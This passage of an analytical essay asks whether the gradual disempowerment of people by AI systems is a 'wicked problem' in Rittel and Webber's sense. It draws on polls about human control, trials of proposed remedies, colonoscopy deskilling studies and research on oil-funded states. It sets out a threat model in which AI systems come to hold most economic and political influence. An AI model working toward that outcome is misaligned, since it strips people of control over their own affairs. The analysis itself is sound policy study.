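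The web data show how hard it is to set a threshold without such records. Suppose a country decided that it must act before half of all web pages contained AI text, and that passing and enforcing a law would take five years. If the recent growth of 8.1 points a year continued, the share would reach 50 per cent in late 2029, so work on the law should have started in late 2024, when the share was about 10 per cent. But growth up to then had been 4.6 points a year, and at that rate the share would have taken almost nine years to reach 50 per cent. The country would have thought it could wait almost four years before starting, and the acceleration would have made its law too late.

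Some indicators may improve as the danger grows. In a simplified model of the transition by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. Falling wages would therefore give no warning during most of the transition. Total output would be an even worse indicator, because it could keep rising throughout.

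People can also satisfy a threshold without serving its purpose. A bank required to have humans make more than 60 per cent of its decisions could pay someone to click "approve" without reviewing them. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow catastrophe. Any official index of human influence would be an obvious target for governments and firms to optimise with AI.

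Thresholds could still serve as partial tests. If society A's scores fell from 55, 20 and 30 to 45, 15 and 20, its index would fall under any positive weights, so people who disagreed about the weights could agree that matters had got worse. A well-designed measure could also refute a particular claim. If a government said that its approval rule had preserved human judgment, and a trial like the bank's showed that officers accepted nearly everything they would have rejected on their own, the claim would be false. Such results would be useful and could arrive within months, but they could not prove that a remedy had worked, because an indicator might stay steady while people lost influence in some way it did not record.

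The fourth criterion holds in part. No immediate test can show whether gradual disempowerment has been solved, because every available indicator measures something that can change independently of people's influence. An ultimate test does exist, but it can only show failure.

Gradual disempowerment meets this criterion more fully than setting a tax rate does, though the tax rate also meets it in part. A finance ministry learns within a year or so whether a new rate has raised more money, which is much of the rate's purpose. With gradual disempowerment, people would be trying to keep their influence, and no current measure tracks that influence as closely as revenue tracks the purpose of a tax.

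## Opinion surveys and value disputes: are remedies true or false, or good or bad?

Suppose researchers had a measure that tracked people's influence as closely as revenue tracks the purpose of a tax. They could tell a government whether a law had preserved that influence, but not whether the law was good, because people disagree about how much influence is worth and who should have it.

Rittel and Webber's third criterion is that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false. Many parties are entitled to judge a public plan by their own interests and values, but none can set the rule for what counts as correct. A parliament can settle which plan goes ahead by voting, but the vote doesn't show who was right.

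### A legal duty to keep a human decision-maker

The strictest version of the human oversight that Kulveit and colleagues suggest would be a law requiring a person, not an AI system, to make each critical decision. The European Union has a milder rule. Article 14 of its AI Act, quoted in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

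Whether such a duty changes outcomes is a factual question, but deciding if the change is worth the drawbacks takes judgment. For example, an agency that decides 100,000 disability claims a year might compare two ways of deciding them.

| | AI system decides | Official decides, with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong awards | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Cost | £1 million | £5 million |

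Once the agency has defined a mistake, every figure here is true or false, and auditors can check it. The duty prevents 1,500 wrong refusals but adds 500 wrong awards, so total mistakes fall from 4,000 to 3,000. Someone who thinks a wrong award is more than three times as bad as a wrong refusal will still conclude that the duty makes decisions worse.

Others will accept that exchange but object to the price, since the extra £4 million could pay for higher benefits. A claimants' group may want officials to keep deciding even if they prevented no mistakes, because claimants can argue with officials and ministers can hold officials to account. The officials' union and the company that sells the AI system both have money at stake.

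Separating the two questions is useful because evidence can change people's minds about the duty without changing their values. If an audit found that officials approved whatever the AI system recommended, anyone who supported the duty because it prevents mistakes would have to stop supporting it or ask for a better duty.

### Living well without influence

No audit would settle whether relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, is bad in itself.

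The best argument that gradual disempowerment isn't bad is that influence is mostly useful for what it gets people. Hardly anyone today has a say in where firms build factories or how central banks set interest rates, and few feel wronged by this. If AI managers gave everyone health, safety and leisure, a law that kept people in charge might make them poorer to preserve a power most had never used. 80,000 Hours includes a version of this argument among the objections to working on the problem, namely that a future without human control might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

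Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. In the extreme case, almost all economic activity would serve AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that no person understands or has any use for. In a related argument, republican political philosophers hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could have a change of heart.

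That last argument mixes a value with a forecast. To separate them, suppose someone could guarantee the comfortable life forever. People who wanted influence only as insurance would no longer object, but people who think humans should govern themselves still would, and no measurement could show that either group was mistaken. In practice, nobody can offer that guarantee, so many people who would accept the arrangement if it were guaranteed have good reason to oppose it.

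It also matters whether the AI systems are conscious. If they were, and their lives went well, the resources they used would not obviously be wasted. 80,000 Hours finds it hard to separate gradual disempowerment from the moral status of digital minds, and warns that replacing people with systems that experience nothing could remove most of the future's value. There is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so even this seemingly factual question can't currently be settled.

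### Rule by a few people or by AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. If a few hundred families owned every large company, such a law would keep the economy in human hands but leave almost everyone without influence over it. Judging whether the law had succeeded would require deciding whether it is better for a few people to hold that influence than for AI systems to hold it.

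The case for leaving power with a few people rather than with AI systems is that those people share other people's needs and feelings. They have friends and children outside work, they can feel shame, and they die, which gives everyone else a chance to regain some influence from their heirs. AI systems might have none of these limits.

On the other side, a small group of owners has its own interests, and rulers have a bad record. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, but that these states still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs. A few families with AI workers and AI soldiers would not face that limit. An AI system designed to serve everyone equally would at least not have family interests of its own.

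Much of this depends on facts, especially whether developers could build such a system and confirm that it worked as intended. But even if they could, and living standards would be the same either way, some people would still want humans in charge because they are human, while others would prefer the impartial machine. People who expected to belong to the few hundred families would have another reason to favour the families.

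Polls only hint at which side the public would take. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 American adults, found that most worry about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worry about people using the models to harm others. These worries are predictions about where harm will come from, so someone could fear human misuse more and still never want an AI system to govern.

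### What people tell pollsters about human control

Pollsters have asked more often about human control in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of the public and experts, who often disagree. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers particular decisions. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

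| Survey | Sample | Question, in paraphrase | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80 per cent: extremely or very important |
| McClain and colleagues | 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the US, August to October 2024 | Do you want more control over how AI is used in your life? | Yes: 55 per cent of adults, 57 per cent of experts |
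| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, which would you rely on? | Both together: 81 per cent; human only: 14; AI only: 3 |
| Quinnipiac University | The same | Would you take a job in which an AI program was your direct supervisor? | Unwilling: 80 per cent; willing: 15 |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, published June 2026 | Do you agree that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch? | Agree: 86 per cent |

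In McClain and colleagues' surveys, 56 per cent of experts but only 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet almost the same share of each group wanted more control over AI, so people apparently don't have to expect harm from it to want a say over it. The expert sample is unweighted and came from conference speakers and authors, so it represents only those who replied. The question was also about personal control, and someone might want to turn off the AI features on a phone without caring who runs the economy.

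None of these questions measures what people would give up to keep human control. In the AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about half of adults rated a rival aim, promoting technological innovation, as extremely or very important. Since 80 and 50 per cent add up to 130, at least about 30 per cent of the sample must have rated both aims that highly. Their answers do not show which aim they would give up if a duty to keep human decision-makers slowed innovation.

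The question about medical scans is better, because it stipulates that the AI tool has been proven more accurate and leaves only the preference open. The 81 per cent who chose a combination may still not have given up any accuracy, as a doctor and an AI tool together could be more accurate than either alone. The 14 per cent who would rely on a human alone made the clearest value judgment, unless they did not believe the tool could be proven more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, read the results as a sign of distrust in AI.

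Answers also depend on what else the question mentions. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight in several ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Most of its policy questions paired an option with the strongest objection to it, but the off-switch question asked only whether people agreed, and it is hard to think of a reason to disagree without being given one.

Support for human control looks less overwhelming when people have to choose. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that voters worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI escaping human control, though it gives no sample size. CBS News found that very few Americans want to stop AI altogether, because most think the United States must develop it faster than China and hope for medical breakthroughs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025),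 a review of attitude studies, describes a 2024 Japanese survey in which people showed no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones. In the March Quinnipiac University poll, Americans opposed, by 51 per cent to 36, the military's use of AI to select targets.

The most careful attempt to measure a trade-off is an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed them pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either government or technology firms, and was either national or international. People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation (about 56 per cent of the time,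 compared with 44). The difference was smaller in India and not statistically significant in China.

This is good evidence that most publics lean towards safety when they have to trade it off against other aims. But the proposals did not state how much innovation people would lose, so the experiment cannot show whether they would accept a 1 per cent fall in income or a 10 per cent fall. Safety is also a different aim from human influence, because a perfectly safe AI system can still take over an official's job.

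Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology did not affect these choices, but that people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Part of the apparent clash of values may therefore be a disagreement about facts, which better evidence could narrow. People's interests may also influence their views. Respondents with high incomes, high education and professional jobs put less emphasis on safety. Among the experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Self-interest could explain this gap, or people who trust companies may be more willing to work for them.

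Even an ideal survey would only record what people wanted when it was taken. Baumann and colleagues gave representative samples of Swiss adults four options, from human-only decisions to fully autonomous AI. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18 per cent in early 2022 to 26 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. A government that based a permanent law on the earlier answers would have misjudged the public 17 months later.

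People's behaviour is no easier to interpret. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that people still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. Rittel and Webber doubted that adding up individual choices reveals what is good for the public, citing air pollution as an example. Similarly, each person may be right to use an AI tool, yet few of them might choose the combined effect.

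### The outcome almost everyone rejects

People have much less room to disagree about absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. A second Quinnipiac University poll, published in September 2026, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The rest may think extinction is unlikely rather than acceptable. Pollsters have little reason to ask people whether they want their basic needs met. Even someone who hoped that AI systems would one day succeed humanity could want everyone alive to be fed.

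Kulveit and colleagues describe how a wealthy economy could fail to feed people. If AI systems used land, energy and raw materials more profitably than people could, they might outbid people for these resources and make necessities unaffordable. Suppose a government responded with a law reserving enough farmland and electricity to supply its population. Nearly everyone would judge the law by whether people could still afford to eat, which is either true or false.

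As with building sewers or feeding a growing population, hardly anyone disputes the law's aim, but people would disagree about how much to spend on it. One version might cut the chance of absolute disempowerment from 5 per cent to 2 per cent and cost 1 per cent of national income, while a stricter version cut it to 1 per cent and cost 10 per cent of income. People could not use evidence to settle whether the extra percentage point of protection was worth another 9 per cent of income. But everyone could agree to reject a third version that cost more than the first and gave less protection.

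This shared standard could cover more remedies than it first appears to. If relative disempowerment usually led to absolute disempowerment, even people who didn't mind losing influence would want to protect it, and the dispute about living well without influence would matter little in practice. Kulveit and colleagues describe ways in which relative disempowerment could become absolute, but nobody knows how likely that is. For now, someone who opposes a duty to keep human decision-makers may have different values from its supporters, a different forecast, or both.

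The third criterion holds in part. It fits remedies for relative disempowerment, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether those remedies are worth having. It hardly fits remedies meant only to prevent absolute disempowerment, because almost everyone would judge them by the same test. Many ordinary policy problems also meet this criterion, and setting a tax rate meets it fully.

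## Trials and reversals: is every remedy a one-shot operation?

People who disagree about a remedy could still agree to try it for a few years and drop it if it went badly. For example, an agency might have officials decide disability claims in one region, let an AI system decide them in another, and compare the results. Rittel and Webber deny that a wicked problem allows such trials. Their fifth criterion is that every solution is a "one-shot operation", because nobody can learn by trial and error and so every attempt counts.

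Rittel and Webber contrast wicked problems with chess, where a player can experiment freely because a lost game seldom affects anyone who doesn't play. The attempted solutions they discuss, freeways and school curricula, leave "traces" that nobody can undo.

However, people can still learn from an action whose effects can't be undone. Pupils who spend a year on a bad curriculum will never get that year back, but if other schools kept the old curriculum, comparing the two groups could reveal the problem in time to spare the next year's pupils. The criterion is therefore weaker wherever someone can arrange a fair comparison.

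### A field experiment on poverty

Rittel and Webber used poverty as an example of a wicked problem, but economists have since run many trials of ways to reduce it, including the field experiments that Arrhenius and Roussos cite against the 1973 paper.

*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports one such experiment, which tested a programme designed by BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organisation. The trials ran between 2007 and 2014 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. In most places, villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth to identify the poorest households. The researchers then randomly assigned about half of the 10,495 eligible households to the programme and compared them with the rest.

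Each chosen household received a productive asset, often livestock or goods to trade. In most countries it also got food or cash for several months, so that it would not have to sell or eat the asset. Staff trained the household and visited it regularly over two years. When the programme ended, participating households were doing better on all ten main outcomes, which included consumption, food security and mental health. A year later they were still ahead on eight of the ten, and the estimated benefits exceeded the costs in five of the six countries.

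Some of the effects lasted much longer. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, followed poor Indian households for ten years after a large transfer of this kind. The gains grew for seven years and were still there in the tenth, partly because household members found better-paid work, often by migrating. The programme left traces, as Rittel and Webber would have predicted, but it was meant to have lasting effects.

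The programme also came out of trial and error. India's Integrated Rural Development Program had earlier tried to help poor people support themselves, and many observers judged it badly targeted and ineffective. BRAC's version kept the basic idea and added much more support.

The six-country experiment tested the whole package, so it could not show which parts were necessary. Adding more groups to a trial can help show this. *Science based public policies* describes a trial that divided 134 Indian villages into three groups to find out why few children were vaccinated. One group got a reliable monthly vaccination camp, another got the camp and a small incentive, such as a bag of lentils, for parents who came, and the third kept its usual clinics. Vaccination rose most in the group that got both the camp and the incentive, and the extra children vaccinated made up for the incentive's cost.

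Some remedies for gradual disempowerment could be tested in randomized trials. An agency could randomly assign its offices to one of three rules: officials decide alone, officials see the AI system's advice first, or officials write down a decision before seeing the advice. Within a year or two, the agency might know which rule kept officials' judgment independent and how each rule affected the number of mistakes.

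Other remedies are too large to randomise. A tax on AI profits changes prices and wages throughout a country, so no household there can serve as an unaffected comparison. The poverty researchers faced this problem on a smaller scale, because a programme for one household might affect its neighbours. In three countries they also chose whole villages at random, which let them measure these effects. To do the same for a national tax, researchers would have to assign it at random across many countries, and governments do not let them do that.

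### Remedies that people can undo

The organisers of a trial need to be able to stop it if it goes badly. For gradual disempowerment, it matters whether people can undo a remedy, and also whether they can undo the loss of influence it was meant to prevent. For example, a parliament can repeal a tax quickly, but it cannot restore a profession that nobody has entered for thirty years.

Recent experience suggests that decisions about AI are often easy to reverse at first. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how a unit at Stanford University spent three months trying an AI system meant to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the system and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and the unit did not keep the system. Klarna, a Swedish payments company,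 had relied on an AI assistant for much of its customer service, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again after its chief executive acknowledged that quality had suffered.

In both cases, people who could do the work were still available. Stanford's doctors had never stopped examining patients, and plenty of people knew how to answer a customer's complaint. But a company that tried to rehire staff after twenty years might find that nobody had trained for the job.

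Governments can change course too. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. This counts against the idea that an AI law is as hard to undo as a freeway. But the delay also means Europe will wait longer to find out whether the oversight rule works, and companies can keep installing systems in the meantime.

A remedy that is easy to reverse is good for learning but may protect people poorly. If a government can drop an approval rule after one bad year, companies that profit from AI have good reason to spend that year lobbying for its repeal. A constitutional amendment would be harder to repeal through lobbying, but if it turned out to be harmful, people would be stuck with it for longer.

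Undoing a remedy also doesn't always restore what came before. If ministers abolished payments funded by a tax on AI profits, households would not get back the wages that the payments had replaced.

### What happens to skill when AI does the looking

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether routine use of AI has lasting effects on people. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that may become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

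Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

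Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less focused and motivated when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. If this is right, three months of AI support was enough to weaken a skill that the doctors had practised for an average of almost 28 years.

The lower detection rate could have other causes, because nobody randomly assigned patients to the period before or after the system arrived. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower in the later period, though they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

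The doctors' workload may be a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more patients may have spent less time inspecting each bowel, but the study has no data on this. Zhou considers the missing data an important gap, since a shorter inspection could itself lower the detection rate.

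Some of the other results also fit an explanation unrelated to skill. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. And with the AI system on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. Either the system recovered only half of what the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

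What happens after the AI system is removed is more relevant to reversibility. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) investigated this at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using an AI system. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

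| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they were using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss of skill in either group. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they do not come from rival research groups.

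The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show much about any one of them.

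Both studies followed doctors who had already learned to work without AI. A doctor who has lost some alertness can probably recover it with practice, but one who never learned to find polyps unaided would have to learn the skill for the first time. If hospitals trained a whole generation with AI always on, older doctors could still teach the skill until they retired. Loss of skill may therefore be easy to reverse for months or years, then become very hard to reverse within a few more years.

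Skill is also only part of influence. The Polish and Norwegian doctors kept their jobs and their authority over patients, and their hospitals could switch the AI system off. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of authority too, and the loss to become "effectively irreversible". No trial can test whether it does, for the same reason that nobody can usefully measure the end state. The evidence from medicine covers only the early part of the process, where the prospects for reversal look fairly good.

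### How many attempts are possible

If people can reverse their losses now but not later, the number of attempts they get depends on how long reversal stays possible. Suppose it stays possible for 12 more years and a remedy takes 4 years to show results. A single country can then make three attempts in sequence, but only the first two can improve a later one, because the third result arrives when the 12 years are over.

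Small changes in these assumptions reduce the number of possible attempts. If it takes a year to pass each law before the four-year trial begins, there is time for only two attempts. If a remedy behaves like the transfers to Indian households, whose benefits grew for seven years, there is time for only one full trial.

Countries can gain time by trying remedies in parallel. If each trial had an independent one-in-five chance of finding a remedy that worked, one country making three attempts would have a 49 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8³). Eight countries making three attempts each would run 24 trials and have a 99.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.8²⁴).

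But the 24 trials would not be independent, because the same firms and AI systems operate in many countries. Suppose four of the jurisdictions buy their AI from one supplier and four from another, each group tries the same remedy at the same time, and whether a remedy works depends entirely on the supplier's product. The four jurisdictions in a group would then always get the same result, so the 24 trials would amount to only six independent ones, and the chance of at least one success would fall to 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. That is still much better than 49 per cent, and the chance would rise if the jurisdictions tried different remedies.

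Firms can also make a useless remedy look successful by moving decisions across borders. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 loan applications, of which people decide 50 and AI systems decide 50. Country A then requires a person to decide every loan made there, so its banks move their 50 automated decisions to B. People now decide all 50 loans in A and 50 of the 150 in B, or 33 per cent. Comparing the two countries would suggest that the rule raised the share of loans decided by people by 67 percentage points, although people decide as many loans as before.

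The poverty trials faced less of this problem, since a goat given to one family does not make a family in another country poorer. Poverty researchers can also expect their lessons to remain useful for several years, but a rule that worked with the AI systems of year 4 may fail with those of year 8, so the results of even a well-run trial can go out of date.

The fifth criterion holds only in part, because people can test many remedies, sometimes with proper experiments, and withdraw those that fail. It fits economy-wide remedies better, and it fits best if a failed attempt uses up time that people cannot get back. Setting a tax rate also meets the criterion in part, but a finance ministry that picks the wrong rate can normally correct it in the next budget, with its powers intact. A government that picks the wrong remedy for disempowerment may have less power to try again. This difference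 depends on Kulveit and colleagues being right that the loss of power eventually becomes permanent.

### Responsibility without a single planner

If some mistakes are permanent, it matters who is accountable for them. Rittel and Webber's tenth criterion is that planners have no right to be wrong and, unlike scientists, are "liable for the consequences of the actions which they generate".

This assumes a planner. Someone chose the route of a freeway, and the people who lost their homes to it know whom to blame. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, needs no deliberate scheme. A company automates to cut its costs, a government funds AI research to keep up with its rivals, and someone who loves an AI companion tries to make such relationships more acceptable. Each may have a good reason. If 10,000 firms each hand over one ten-thousandth of a country's important decisions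 to AI, people no longer make any of those decisions, but every firm can truthfully say that its choice made almost no difference.

Existing liability mostly covers narrower wrongs. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules. Once the human oversight duty applies, for example, they can fine a provider for selling a high-risk system that people cannot properly oversee. This gives the provider a reason to build the system well, but it does not make the provider answerable for what happens when thousands of employers lawfully use a well-built system. If a haulage company replaces its dispatchers with a compliant product, neither the company nor its supplier has broken the Act.

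A general right to compensation would not help much either, because victims would struggle to prove their case. If AI caused the fall in the Polish detection rate, about 60 of every 1,000 patients examined without AI had an adenoma that the doctor missed but would previously have found. No patient could show that he or she was one of the 60. A court can deal more easily with a doctor who carelessly misses a growth than with a small decline in attention across a whole profession.

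Governments could make somebody responsible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the medical principle "do no harm" could cover doctors' abilities as well as patients' health. A hospital with a duty to protect its doctors' skill would have to check how well they worked without AI, and could be at fault if it ignored a decline. A national law could require a minister to report each year on how much influence people had kept. The minister would not have caused the problem, but voters would at least know who was meant to monitor it.

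Such a minister might then be afraid to experiment, since they would be personally blamed for every failed trial. Medicine has a partial answer. In the trial behind the Polish study, patients were examined with or without AI depending on the date, and an ethics committee accepted this because both methods were part of routine care. The doctors could discover that one method was worse without having wronged the patients who got it. Governments could similarly agree in advance on a trial's limits, its end date and what would stop it early, so that ministers could be wrong within those terms without being held at fault.

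The tenth criterion, that planners are answerable for the consequences of their actions, holds in part. It fits the people who choose remedies, since a minister whose approval rule ruins an industry will have to answer for it. But in practice, most of the people whose decisions add up to the harm face no consequences for being wrong. Many other problems also meet this criterion, and setting a tax rate meets it more fully, because one government sets the rate and voters can remove it. The weaker fit here is worrying because many of the people best placed to prevent the loss have little reason to fear causing it.

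## Historical comparison: is the problem unique, and can its solutions be listed?

Rittel and Webber's seventh criterion is that every wicked problem is "essentially unique". A minister responsible for preserving people's influence would probably begin by asking what had worked elsewhere, but if the problem is wicked, copying the answer is risky.

Rittel and Webber argue that every wicked problem is essentially unique because, however many similarities it shares with an earlier problem, one further difference may matter more than all of them. If a city copied San Francisco's subway, for example, a difference in commuters' habits might outweigh every similarity between the two cities. No two quadratic equations are identical either, but the same formula solves them all, because mathematicians know exactly which features an equation needs for the formula to work. Rittel and Webber describe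 part of the planner's skill with wicked problems as "the art of not knowing too early which type of solution to apply".

The criterion, read literally, would fit every problem, because nobody could ever prove that no such difference exists. A more useful test is to take the closest precedents and see whether anyone can name a difference large enough to keep a remedy borrowed from them from working.

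### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil as an example of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after "rent", the income an owner gets from a scarce resource beyond what it costs to produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits Hussein Mahdavy with the modern meaning of the term, a state that receives large payments from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in their 1987 edited book, *The Rentier State*. Beblawi added that the state receives the money directly, and that only a few people help to earn it while the majority distribute or spend it. Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how they are governed.

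This comes close to describing a state that lives on AI profits, with data centres in place of oil fields. One difference is that Beblawi's rents come from abroad, whereas AI companies might sell mostly to households at home. The state would then still need those households to have money.

Ross adds that oil could also hold back democracy by paying for police and soldiers, and by making a country rich without the social changes that usually lead to democratic government. The case studies give mixed evidence on whether taxation leads people to demand a say in government. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchant class, and Laurie Brand found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation when foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury, however, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle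 East had ever led to demands for democracy, though it had led to revolts.

Ross tested the claim more widely with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. After he controlled for other likely causes, states that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals showed the same pattern, but exporters of other commodities did not. That difference is suggestive for AI, since growing crops takes many more workers than pumping oil. But crop revenue also goes mostly to private sellers rather than the state, which could also explain the difference.

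### Two centuries of data

Comparing countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark can mislead, because some other lasting difference between them could explain both Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore tracked each country over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil keeps autocrats in power, a country should become less democratic as its resource income grows. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight seemed to fit this pattern, while 19 showed the reverse and 26 showed no clear pattern. Higher oil income went with more democracy in a larger model of 163 countries, which controlled for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no "resource curse".

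Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. For most of those two centuries, countries produced very little oil. None produced $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies also took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized or renegotiated control, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

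From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often as the producers. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers, the others were five times as likely to become democratic.

Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states only against their own past. Suppose oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale while other countries rise from 40 to 70. A researcher who looked only at the oil states would see that they had become more democratic but miss that they had gained 20 points less than the other countries.

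The timing is good evidence for the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues rely on. Oil seems to have mattered politically only once the money reached governments, although Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The average effect is modest and depends on the assumed date of the change. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think these averages understate what oil does in autocracies, because other studies find that it keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies.

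For AI, the exception for democracies is the most important finding in the debate, because many of the countries likely to adopt AI early are democracies. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, also find that sudden resource income has no effect on a democracy's political system. Guyana recently became a large oil producer, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse would predict.

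Other researchers doubt that oil has a general effect on democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of three measures of democracy and political freedom, while *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti) reports that the effect differs between countries. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) says scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but reports substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The oil record therefore gives fair support to the claim that a government that needs its citizens less can refuse them power for longer, but much weaker support to the claim that citizens who already have power will lose it.

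If citizens have influence because governments depend on them, they should regain some of it when oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores were on average about 9 percentage points higher, relative to the general trend among these oil producers. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections became more competitive. Some other event that coincided with the peaks could explain these changes, and the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. Even so, the result suggests that people can recover influence after decades of not being needed for revenue.

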